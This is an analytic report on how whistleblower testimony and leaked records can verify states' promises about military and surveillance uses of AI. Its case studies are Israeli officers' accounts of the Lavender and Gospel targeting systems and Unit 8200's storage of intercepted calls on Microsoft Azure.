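# Whistleblowers and leaked testimony as evidence of how states use AI

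## What insiders can show about a state's use of AI

States use artificial intelligence (AI) to propose military targets, search intercepted communications and flag people to the police. They do most of this in secret, and much of the public record comes from insiders, including officers who talked to journalists, contractors who copied files and officials who briefed reporters anonymously. An *insider disclosure* is information about a state's conduct that someone with inside access passes on without permission, as testimony or documents. Governments have recently begun to promise limits on their own use of AI. Other governments will want to know whether a state is keeping its promises, and insider disclosures can help them find out because the people best placed to tell them often work for that state.

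### Promises about use

A *use commitment* is a state's promise about what it will or will not do with AI. It restricts how people use machines and software, not which ones the state may build or own, so inspectors can't check it by counting objects as they can with a treaty that caps missile numbers. The *inspected state* is the one whose compliance is in question, and the *verifier* is the state or body that checks.

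After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held talks in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that finds and attacks a single truck on its own breaks the first promise but perhaps not the second. Neither version defines "involved". On a loose reading, the word covers an officer who taps "approve" on a list of forty names as well as one who studies the evidence for an hour.

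About a week after the interview, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. In 2024, the White House had announced a much narrower promise, saying that Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Reuters, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, 2024). After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, China's state news agency, Xinhua, published a list of results, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). It included a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, but no limit on military use. A verifier who had only Bessent's account of the November understanding would first have to decide which of its two wordings to check.

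### Why outsiders see so little

The people who run a state's AI system, or approve what it proposes, can see details of its use that are hard to observe from outside. To an outside observer, a strike that a commander weighed carefully looks the same as one that software proposed and nobody examined. Satellites can find a data centre and suggest its size, but general-purpose chips can run almost any computation. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that most details of AI development stay invisible by default. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also see a "large leap" from locating a data centre to knowing what its owner does with it, and note that tests of public AI products would miss systems that a state keeps to itself. Their proposals cover work that occupies thousands of advanced chips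 for months, while a narrow military application may need far less computing power. Intelligence agencies sometimes learn more, but a government that publishes their findings may reveal its sources and methods.

Engineers have looked for ways around this dependence on people. Harack and colleagues review four approaches to verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons: limit which functions the AI can control, show that the device lacks the computing power for forbidden behaviour, show that an approved model is the one installed, or show that soldiers used the device within the rules. They judge the last the hardest. Under one proposal, each weapon would log its actions and commit to the log cryptographically, so that later changes could be detected. A neutral party could then analyse the log, possibly years later. The human analysts would learn about the state's operations and equipment, which few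 militaries would accept. If the military stored the logs on its own premises, the verifier would also have to check that they were the real operational data.

Researchers disagree about how much insiders can reveal about a state's use of AI. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes among six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle be enough to verify compliance on its own. But they call the effectiveness of these programmes unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. They expect methods that rely on staff to be weak where a handful of people can run the system. Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic. A state can keep the forbidden work away from anyone who might report it, staff it with loyalists, or threaten families in private. For the rest of their analysis, they assume that whistleblower systems can help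 in open fields such as academic research but not in militaries or secret government projects. Their judgment concerns programmes that the inspected state has agreed to. Some of the best-known disclosures about AI came out of militaries and intelligence agencies without such an agreement, so insiders there can sometimes provide evidence. Nobody could have counted on those disclosures in advance, however, which is consistent with the pessimistic view.

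### Four questions to put to a disclosure

People often take a leak as proof of more than it contains. A leaked contract becomes evidence that a government is spying on everyone, or an operator's story about one bad night becomes evidence of policy. It helps to put the same four questions to every case:

1. Does the system exist?
2. What does it do?
3. What rule governs its use?
4. Did the people using it follow the rule?

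The existence of an AI capability is usually the easiest thing for insiders to establish. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, whereas proving that it lacks one takes a great deal of evidence and still leaves room for something hidden. A single authentic manual or invoice can settle that a capability exists.

What a system does is harder to show, because its behaviour in service may differ from its described purpose. Much of the dispute about military AI concerns *decision-support systems*, software that recommends or ranks options, such as possible targets, while a human formally decides. The best-known example is Lavender, which Israeli officers described to journalists in 2024. A technical specification can show that the software produces a ranked list, but not how often the list is wrong or whether officers treat it as advice or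 as an order.

The third question is about rules. These may be a statute, a classified order or something a colonel said at a briefing, and they can change within days. A published rule is weak evidence of the rules a state actually follows. Harack and colleagues observe that a state might show a verifier its laws, and even show that it enforces them, and still have great difficulty proving that it was not secretly countermanding them.

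Compliance concerns particular events, and insiders tend to know about these. Their testimony can therefore disprove a general claim, such as that every strike is properly reviewed, by supplying one well-attested exception, even though no number of reviewed strikes could prove it. But an exception may be the work of one careless crew, so before calling it a violation by the state, a verifier would want to know whether superiors ordered it, knew of it or punished it.

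### Testimony, documents and motives

A witness can explain how a practice worked, answer follow-up questions and describe things nobody wrote down, but may also misremember or exaggerate. When journalists withhold the witness's name, readers have to trust the journalists' checks. Documents are often dated, and their wording does not change to suit an interviewer. They do need *authentication*, which means showing that a document is what it appears to be. Even an authenticated document can be misread. For example, a genuine slide may come from a sales pitch, or a plan may describe a system that the agency never built.

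The best support for either kind of evidence is *corroboration*, meaning evidence for the same claim that does not depend on the original source. Ten newspaper reports that quote the same officer count as one source. A procurement record, a satellite image or an account from someone in another unit corroborates the officer's claim if it supports the claim and did not originate with the officer.

How the source came to know something also matters. Sources have first-hand knowledge if they saw the screen, wrote the code or signed the order, and second-hand knowledge if a colleague told them about it. Secret organisations limit first-hand knowledge through *compartmentation*, the division of secret work so that each person knows only a small part of it. An officer who approved targets may know exactly how long each approval took but not how the software scored the targets, while the engineer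 who wrote the scoring code may never have seen an approval. Each can give good evidence on one of the four questions and only hearsay on another, often in the same interview, so a careful reader judges each claim separately.

Insiders also disclose information for different reasons. A *whistleblower* is an insider who deliberately reports what he or she believes to be wrongdoing. A *leak* is any unauthorised release of inside information, whatever the motive, including releases by officials who want to win a budget fight, embarrass a rival or prepare the public for a decision. What these officials release may be true, but they select what helps their case and withhold what complicates it. A whistleblower more often risks *retaliation*, which is punishment for disclosing and can range from dismissal to prison or violence. This risk makes casual invention less likely, but it does not prevent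 honest mistakes, such as believing that a lawful practice is a crime. Readers usually cannot tell which kind of insider an unnamed source is.

### How far a report should move a verifier

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief on new evidence, gives a way to put these considerations together. In terms of odds it reads:

**posterior odds = prior odds × P(report | violation) ÷ P(report | compliance)**

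The prior odds are the odds of a violation before the report arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The fraction is the probability that such a report would appear if the state were breaking its commitment, divided by the probability that it would appear if the state were keeping it.

In a hypothetical case, a state has promised that an officer will review every target its software proposes. Based on what it already knows, the verifier puts the probability that the state routinely skips the review at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Then an officer comes forward and says that the unit skipped it. The verifier estimates that a report like this had a 10% chance of appearing if the state was violating its promise and a 2% chance if it was complying, since people sometimes bear grudges or misunderstand what they see. The report was therefore five times as likely to appear if the state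 was violating its promise.

| Evidence so far | Ratio for the latest report | Odds of a violation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One officer's report | 5 | 5 to 4 | 56% |
| A second, independent report | 5 | 25 to 4 | 86% |
| A second report that only repeats the first | 1 | 5 to 4 | 56% |

In the last row, the second officer merely heard the story from the first and would pass it on whether or not it was true. The two probabilities in the ratio are therefore equal, and the odds do not change. Most real cases fall between the last two rows. Two officers from the same unit may both have seen the practice and also discussed it for months. If the verifier gives the second report a ratio of two instead of five, the probability rises to 71%.

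Independence also matters when a state is trying to escape detection. Harack and colleagues give the example of two checks that a cheating state could evade with probabilities of 20% and 5%. If the checks are independent, the state has a 1% chance of evading both, but the second check adds little if the same trick defeats both.

A report can be strong evidence even when reports are unlikely, because its strength depends on the ratio between the chance of receiving it if the claim is true and the chance if it is false. Chances of 10% and 2% give the same ratio as 50% and 10%. Fear of punishment can therefore make reports rare without making them less informative, as long as it deters true and false reports in the same proportion. (What a verifier can conclude from silence is a separate question, which depends on the channels open to people who want to report.) A political leak can be likely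 to appear and still be weak evidence. Suppose an official would have planted the story with a probability of 60% if it were true and 50% if it were false. The ratio is 1.2, so the verifier's estimate rises only from 20% to 23%.

The prior matters as much as the report. A friendly government that began at 2% would reach only about 9% after the first officer's report and 34% after the second, so two governments can read the same testimony in good faith and disagree about what it proves. One report can still greatly reduce a verifier's confidence. Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence in compliance as a level that a verifier might accept, and a single report with a likelihood ratio of five would lower it to 64%.

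These figures are judgments, and nobody has good statistics on how often people invent stories about secret military software. The formula is still useful because it requires the verifier to estimate how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, which is easy to forget when an account is vivid. The verifier also has to apply it separately to each of the four questions. An authentic operating manual might be hundreds of times more likely to turn up if the system exists than if it does not. But as evidence that officers skipped the review it requires, the manual has a ratio close to one, because it would be the same whether or not they did the review.

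## Israeli officers' accounts of the Lavender and Gospel targeting systems

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by the Palestinian movement Hamas crossed from the Gaza Strip into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took around 250 hostages. Israel responded with one of the deadliest air campaigns of this century. During the first six months of the war, Israeli intelligence personnel told the journalist Yuval Abraham how software helped them find targets. Abraham published their accounts in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The accounts describe two decision-support systems: the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which proposes buildings and other sites to bomb, and Lavender, which rates people.

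### The Gospel

Abraham spoke to seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence for +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published on 30 November 2023. They said the Gospel processed more data than tens of thousands of officers could and recommended places to attack, including the homes of suspected junior militants. A former officer said that someone looked over the targets before each attack but did not need to spend much time on them. Another source had worked in the Targets Administrative Division, which the army set up in 2019 to produce targets faster using AI. The source said that staff there worked from a checklist and felt the army judged them by how many targets they generated.

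Five sources said that the file on each home included an estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill. Commanders set a limit on this number. Under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", for example, officers could attack any target with an estimate of five civilian deaths or fewer.

The army had confirmed the Gospel's existence independently of these sources. On 2 November it announced that it was using the system to produce targets at a fast pace. Earlier in 2023 its former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, had told the Israeli news site Ynet that an AI-based machine generated 100 new targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, compared with the 50 a year that analysts had once produced. Kochavi was boasting, and his figure does not show how many of the proposed targets were sound.

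The insiders also described how people worked with the system, though some of them knew it from earlier wars. One security official who had helped attack targets in previous operations told Abraham that "to my understanding" the army could now mark the home of any Hamas fighter, whatever his rank. This was an informed guess about a new policy, and officers who had served under it confirmed the guess to Abraham a few months later.

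### What six officers said about Lavender

Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, which +972 Magazine published on 3 April 2024. All six had served in the current war and worked directly with AI-generated targets.

The officers said that Lavender learned from data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group. It identified features these people shared and searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose a cut-off, and people who scored above it became potential targets.

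In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after analysts had confirmed each man's identity and role by hand. After 7 October it decided that any member of Hamas's military wing could be bombed at home. Analysts could not vet tens of thousands of people individually. About two weeks into the war, according to the sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names from Lavender and found 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. For junior militants, they only had to check that the target was a man, which they could do by listening to his voice.

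Officers next entered the names into tracking programs. One of these, "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a targeted man entered his family's house, and the air force then bombed the house, usually at night. One source added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He told Abraham that, in retrospect, this seemed a serious decision for someone of his rank to make.

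It is easy to read all this as the joint testimony of six people, but the individual claims rest on smaller numbers:

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people | Four officers |
| Junior militants were attacked only with unguided bombs | Three officers |
| The army set a fixed number of civilian deaths that it would accept for each junior militant | Two officers, one of whom put it at up to 20 and the other at up to 15 |
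| A review took about 20 seconds | One officer, "B." |
| The training data included civil defence workers | One source who had worked with the data science team |
| The mass bombing of junior militants ended after a week or two | One officer, "E." |

The 20-second review, probably the best-known detail of the affair, comes from B.'s description of his own routine. Later that month, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* attributed it to "intelligence officers" in the plural.

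The officers also disagreed about timing. E. claimed that the army stopped bombing junior militants in large numbers after "the first week or two". If the army approved wholesale use of the lists two weeks into the war, the two practices hardly overlapped. Another source remembered that a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, the tracking lists grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. A. said that the allowance of 20 civilians applied for most of the time he served, while B. recalled a limit that fell from 15 to five and then rose again. These accounts don't form a single chronology, though people who worked different shifts in different rooms could all be telling the truth.

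### The 10% error rate

The officers' accounts do not support multiplying the 10% error rate by 37,000 to get 3,700 people marked by mistake. B. said that 37,000 was a peak and that the total depended on the threshold the army set for counting someone as a Hamas operative. On days without enough targets, B.'s unit attacked people with lower ratings. The sample probably tested only one threshold, and people added when the threshold is lowered are more likely to be listed by mistake. Nobody outside the army knows the real figures, but an invented example shows the effect. If a strict threshold marked 20,000 people with 10% errors, and a looser one added 17,000 more with 30% errors, the whole list would contain 7,100 mistakes, or 19%.

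It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. In one passage Abraham wrote that the sample measured affiliation with Hamas, and in another that the remaining 10% did not belong to its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's ministries and police, so a policeman could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. The source who had worked with the data science team said he was troubled that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and trained Lavender partly on employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He thought this made the software more likely to pick out civilians who communicated in similar ways.

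The sample size is a smaller problem. If the staff checked 300 names and found 10% wrong, the true error rate at that setting was probably between 7% and 14%.

The officers gave plausible causes for the mistakes. Lavender flagged militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. B. said most errors arose because the target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. Even so, wrongly marking 3,700 people out of 2.3 million would be a false alarm for fewer than two residents in every thousand. Because the software scores so many people, it can classify nearly every civilian correctly and still list thousands of them as militants.

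### The sources and the Guardian

In an interview with Dixon (2025), in *Reflections on covering Israel at war*, Abraham said some of his sources were whistleblowers who wanted other Israelis to know what was happening, while others talked openly because they thought everything the army did in the war was justified. He said some of the people he approached had joined or rejoined the intelligence corps out of horror at the 7 October massacre, but soon concluded that they were taking part in atrocities.

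The Lavender article includes both support for and criticism of the war. One officer argued that verifying a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time and that errors had to be accepted in war. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, but he agreed to be interviewed partly because he had come to think that killing so many Palestinians would endanger Israelis in the long run. Hostility to the war can't easily explain the officers' account, because those who defended the war gave it too.

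In the article, Abraham identifies the officers only by letters and does not explain how he confirmed their posts, but he does describe some of his other checks. Five sources in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, confirmed who had written a pseudonymous book about target-finding machines. He also interviewed local people about strikes that the officers described. One source said that the army had authorised the deaths of about 300 civilians to kill the Hamas commander Ayman Nofal on 17 October 2023. A resident of the refugee camp that was hit told Abraham that the bombs had destroyed 16 to 18 houses, and a paramedic had counted 50 to 70 casualties on the first day. The residents corroborate the strike and its scale, but they could not know how many civilian deaths the army had authorised.

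The officers' knowledge also had limits. A. and B. served in target operation rooms, so they would have known what they had to check and how many civilian deaths the rules allowed, but they were less well placed to know how the software calculated a rating. The source from the data science side knew about the training data, but his work alone would not have shown him how long reviews took. Abraham did not say that any of the six took part in the accuracy test, so the 90% figure may be second-hand.

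Abraham shared the six accounts with the Guardian before publication, and the newspaper ran its own story, *‘The machine did it coldly’* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), on the same day. The Guardian made clear that the officers had given their testimony to Abraham. Its decision to publish after examining the material gives some reassurance about his work. The Guardian also put detailed questions to the army and received a detailed answer. But it found no new witness, so a verifier should count the two publications as one report.

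### The army's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) sent the Guardian a long statement, which it also published on its website. The IDF denied using any AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and also required an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm. It said it did not make these assessments "categorically". It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

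The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) is a slightly longer version of the statement on the army's page. It begins with a sentence missing from that page, in which the army called some of the claims baseless and said others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. The army did not say which claims were which. Four days after the reports appeared, its spokesman Nadav Shoshani publicly defended using Lavender to gather and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets, according to UPI (2024).

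Much of the statement concerns what the directives require. The directives could have demanded an independent examination even if an officer spent 20 seconds on a target. The denial that the army used predictive AI, however, is a factual claim that outside evidence can test.

### Does Lavender predict who is a militant?

Some of that evidence came from the army's own officers before any leak. In February 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, "Colonel Yoav", gave a talk at Tel Aviv University about a tool for "finding new terrorists". Abraham obtained footage and slides of it. The colonel said that the system compared people with known militants and ranked the results, and that it had helped to identify Hamas missile squad commanders during the 2021 war. He stressed that humans made the final decisions.

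Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the same presentation and identified the method as positive unlabelled learning. Developers use this technique when they have confirmed examples of one group, here militants, and a much larger population they know little about. The software looks for people in that population who resemble the confirmed examples. The unlabelled people include both civilians and undiscovered militants, so the developers cannot calculate the false-alarm rate directly from the training data. They have to investigate a sample of the people the software flags, which is what Abraham's sources said the intelligence staff did.

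The lecture is hard to reconcile with the army's denial. The army could argue the colonel was talking about a different tool, or one it no longer used in 2024. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another system built on the same technology, which leaves the first possibility open. So the lecture shows that Unit 8200 had a system that predicted who was a militant, but insiders are still needed to connect that system with the name Lavender.

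The commander of Unit 8200, Yossi Sariel, had set out the same idea in *The Human-Machine Team*, published in 2021 under the name "Brigadier General Y.S." He proposed a "target machine" that would draw on hundreds or thousands of clues, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phones and addresses, though humans would still decide whether to attack. Sariel wrote the book on sabbatical in the United States before he took over the unit. It describes a plan, so it is only weak evidence of what the unit later built.

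At the end of December 2024, The Washington Post published an investigation that drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people who knew the systems. Three of them said that Lavender gave each person a score for the likelihood of being a militant. The factors they listed closely match the examples in Sariel's book. His engineers may have built what he had described, or the sources may have read his book or Abraham's earlier article, which quoted the same passages.

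The New York Times had published its own, larger investigation a few days earlier. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Sixteen people told reporters about databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses, one of them code-named Lavender. This account sounds much closer to the army's description than to Abraham's.

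Both descriptions can be accurate, because a model can calculate scores that a database then stores beside phone numbers and addresses. The same system would look like a database to an infantry intelligence officer who looked up a name and like a classifier to an engineer who set the cut-off. Calling Lavender a database does not settle whether the army's rules allowed officers to strike someone merely because his name was in it.

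It is also unclear how old Lavender is. Abraham wrote that the army had developed it to create human targets in this war, but also that officers had previously used its lists as an aid. The Post dated it to 2020, and the Times described databases that Israel had "long maintained". The system may have existed for years before the army gave it a much larger role.

Accounts of the Gospel also differ. Abraham's sources described software that marks buildings. The Post's sources described an umbrella system that took in estimates from hundreds of algorithms, including Lavender. Sophia Goodfriend, writing in the London Review of Books in September 2024, described a tool that finds where Lavender's targets live or store weapons. Several intelligence veterans confirmed to Goodfriend that the army had used Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" widely in Gaza. Human Rights Watch separately confirmed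 that the army was using a tool that alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, but could not confirm other technical details.

### How many civilians could officers put at risk?

Abraham's sources had said that the army tolerated 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and this claim has the best documentary support of any in their account. The Times reported that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 the military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to strike low-ranking fighters and endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. The reporters reviewed dozens of military records and verified the orders with officers who knew their contents. In earlier conflicts, the limit had often been zero and only rarely ten or more.

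A.'s figure of 20 therefore holds up. B.'s figure of 15 doesn't match any of the categories the Times described, which are 0, 5, 10 and 20. B. may have misremembered or worked under a local limit. The Post also reported a figure of about 15, based on soldiers' testimonies to the Israeli human rights group Breaking the Silence.

According to the Times, on 5 November 2023 the leadership began to require special permission for strikes that would endanger more than ten civilians, if the target was a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat. This agrees with the officers' recollection that the limit changed during the war, but not with the dates and numbers B. gave. The Times also cited Airwars, a London-based monitoring group, which had documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. That count does not rely on Israeli officers' testimony and is consistent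 with a permissive rule, but it cannot show what anyone had authorised or whether software had proposed the targets.

The army acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but maintained that they remained lawful. Its earlier denial of "categorical" assessments is consistent with the order if read narrowly, since officers could have weighed each strike separately under a general ceiling of 20. Abraham's sources said that they did not. The order proves that the ceiling existed but does not show whether officers weighed each strike separately.

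### How much did people check?

The Washington Post's sources gave the clearest account of how the requirements changed. Two said analysts had needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to validate a Lavender prediction, and that the army cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier told the Post poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all. Another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male, as Abraham's sources had also said.

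At least eight officers told the Times that the amount of checking varied by unit. Some would confirm a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The army denied that this was ever its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

The Post reported that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel took between three minutes and five hours, and that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the "target factory". At B.'s pace of 20 seconds per name, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At five hours per name, the same list would take 300 people more than 600 hours each. The two accounts need not conflict, because B. was describing reviews of junior militants whom Lavender had marked, while the Post's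 range also covers targets from the Gospel. But B.'s figure can't be taken as typical of Israeli practice as a whole.

Other insiders described pressure and technical failures that had little to do with Lavender. A reservist whom Goodfriend called David said that the army turned his surveillance unit into a targeting unit when the war began and that its commander lowered standards because he wanted to show results. An intelligence officer told the Associated Press that he had seen targeting mistakes caused by bad machine translation from Arabic into Hebrew. The AP investigation, *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), drew on interviews with current and former Israeli officials and on internal company data about cloud services. The army told the reporters that an Arabic speaker was supposed to check translations. It also said that its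 AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy". This was a noticeable change from its statement to the Guardian ten months earlier, which had called the tools in question mere information systems.

This testimony is compatible with two different findings about the army. If its directives demanded an independent examination throughout, then B. and the troops in the Gaza division broke them, and the army failed to notice or did not mind. If commanders had relaxed the requirement, these officers were following a lax rule. Abraham's sources support the second reading. They said that the army had approved the lists after the accuracy test and expected officers to treat them almost as orders. The Post's soldier described poor training, which makes the first reading more plausible for at least one division. A written order about Lavender could settle the matter, as the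 order of 7 October did for civilian casualties, but no such order has become public.

The difference would matter a good deal to a verifier. Either way, B.'s role would satisfy a loose reading of a promise to keep humans "involved", though he said he contributed only a stamp of approval.

### Few officers, few weeks and no records

Abraham's report makes very large claims on the word of six unnamed officers. Later investigations cite far more witnesses, but most are also anonymous, and some could be the same six officers talking to another newspaper. Sixteen people told the Times about the databases that included Lavender, so at least ten of them were not among the six. But the three who said that a listing could be enough might all have been among the six, and so might the three who described scoring to the Post. The best evidence that Lavender exists is therefore clearly independent of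 Abraham's report, while the officers' evidence on scoring and on skipped checks may not be, though the lecture provides separate evidence of scoring.

The Post noted that describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, so honest sources have as much reason as dishonest ones to stay anonymous.

A second doubt concerns how much the officers could see. Most of what they described happened in the first weeks of the war, when the army was in shock and its bank of vetted targets was running out. Abraham's sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped generating junior targets in bulk for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure. E. thought the army wanted to save bombs in case of a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. The officers' testimony is good evidence of what happened where they worked in the autumn of 2023, but it does not establish how Israel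 selects targets today.

The army has not released a target file, a log of reviews or the result of the accuracy test. Testimony alone still changed the thinking of Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. In early 2024 Sylvia thought it unlikely that the IDF was using AI with much autonomy, according to RUSI's *Gaza civilian deaths test Israel's AI precision claims* (2024). In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published after the Lavender report, Sylvia wrote that the new reporting had challenged many assumptions and that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy. But Sylvia added that nobody could fully judge the claims unless the army gave access to its systems.

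The army's refusal to release its records is very weak evidence against it, because a military at war would keep them secret whether or not they were embarrassing. Some records probably exist. The Post reported that an analyst could click through to the information behind an individual prediction. It also reported that senior commanders received reports that did not distinguish the software's findings from those of human sources, so a general who denied relying on AI could have been sincere but wrong. An auditor with access could sample strikes from October 2023 and look up what information the officer had in front of him for each one and, if the system logged it, how long he took.

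### Where the claims stand in 2026

It is established that both systems exist and that Israel used the Gospel to produce targets on a large scale, which the army itself advertised. Unit 8200 had software that rated people by their resemblance to known militants, and officers used Lavender to look for targets. The October 2023 order that let officers endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking fighter is among the best-documented parts of these accounts. There is also good evidence that some units did little to check Lavender's output in the first weeks of the war, though this evidence still comes from unnamed people.

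The army and the officers still disagree about whether cursory checks were policy and whether anyone weighed military advantage against civilian harm in individual strikes on junior militants. The army has not withdrawn its denial that it used AI to predict who was a terrorist. The evidence against that denial is strong, unless the army meant "system" or "use" in a narrow sense.

Nobody outside the army has been able to check the 37,000 names or the 10% error rate, and the 20-second review is one man's account of his own work. It is also unknown how many people died because Lavender had marked them. +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* reports that Abraham later revealed an internal Israeli intelligence database, which implied that 83% of the dead in Gaza were civilians. But that figure covers all deaths and does not separate people Lavender marked from those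 who died in other attacks. Even the army might struggle to work out from its own files how many deaths Lavender led to, because it rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed when it reviewed a strike, according to 11 officers who spoke to the Times.

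## Leaked records of Israeli military use of Microsoft and Google services

The Israeli army has not released the records that would test what its officers said about Lavender. In August 2025 journalists made new claims about Unit 8200. This time Microsoft also held some of the relevant records, because the unit was renting storage from it, and the company hired lawyers to review its own files.

### "No evidence to date"

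Microsoft sells storage, computing power and AI services through Azure, its cloud platform. In January 2025 the Guardian and other outlets reported that the Israeli military had relied on Microsoft's technology during the war in Gaza. The company reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. In May, after interviews with dozens of employees, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had "found no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It also said it had no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service or AI code of conduct.

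These terms work like a private use commitment. The customer agrees to keep humans overseeing the AI and not to use the services for mass surveillance of civilians, and Microsoft can cut off a customer who breaks the agreement. Microsoft was therefore in the position of checking whether a state that paid it for services kept the agreement.

Microsoft acknowledged in its May statement that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, and that it could not see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply.

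### The archive of phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published a joint investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. According to the Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, Unit 8200 had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' mobile phone calls a day in a segregated area of Azure since 2022.

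+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* explains that Israel had intercepted Palestinian calls for years, but the unit's own servers could hold only those of tens of thousands of "suspects", so officers had to choose in advance whose calls to keep. Sources said that with Azure, the unit typically kept everyone's calls for about a month, so an officer could listen to earlier calls by someone who had only just attracted attention. The unit also had software that scanned text messages and rated how dangerous each one seemed. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026), the military also used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted material, and could then compare the results with the output of its AI targeting systems.

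The leaked documents' strongest evidence concerns Microsoft's business relationship with the Israeli military. They record a meeting in late 2021 between Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Sariel wanted to move up to 70% of the unit's data to Azure, including top secret material, and Nadella suggested starting with certain workloads and working up to that level. The files also suggest that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, but they do not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

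Sariel apparently never told Nadella that the data would include phone calls. The meeting records refer to "sensitive workloads", and Microsoft said that Nadella had attended only the last ten minutes and had not discussed the content. Nadella may therefore have backed the move without knowing what Microsoft would store, though other documents suggest that its engineers knew to expect raw intelligence, including audio files.

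The claims about how officers used the calls rest on testimony. Three Unit 8200 sources said the archive had helped officers prepare airstrikes. One said that before bombing someone in a crowded area, officers would examine the calls of people nearby. Another intelligence officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it looked for an excuse in the archive. Several sources defended the project and said it had prevented attacks on Israelis.

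By a rough estimate, the reported storage was easily large enough for the reported project. "A million calls an hour" was a slogan inside the unit, and +972 Magazine described it as a goal. That rate would mean 24 million calls a day from about 5.3 million people, or between four and five per resident, including infants. If the average call lasted three minutes and the unit kept each for 30 days, the archive would contain 36 million hours of audio. The journalists equated 11,500 terabytes with about 200 million hours, so 36 million hours would fill only about 2,100 terabytes. These figures leave much of the storage unexplained, and it could have held drone video or other material.

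Microsoft replied that it was not aware of anyone using Azure to store such data. The IDF first said only that it worked with companies under legally supervised agreements. After publication, it said that Microsoft did not work with it on storing or processing data and never had.

### What Covington & Burling examined

On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, helped by technical consultants, to investigate what it called "additional and precise allegations". On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said Microsoft had therefore disabled specified subscriptions, including some storage and AI services.

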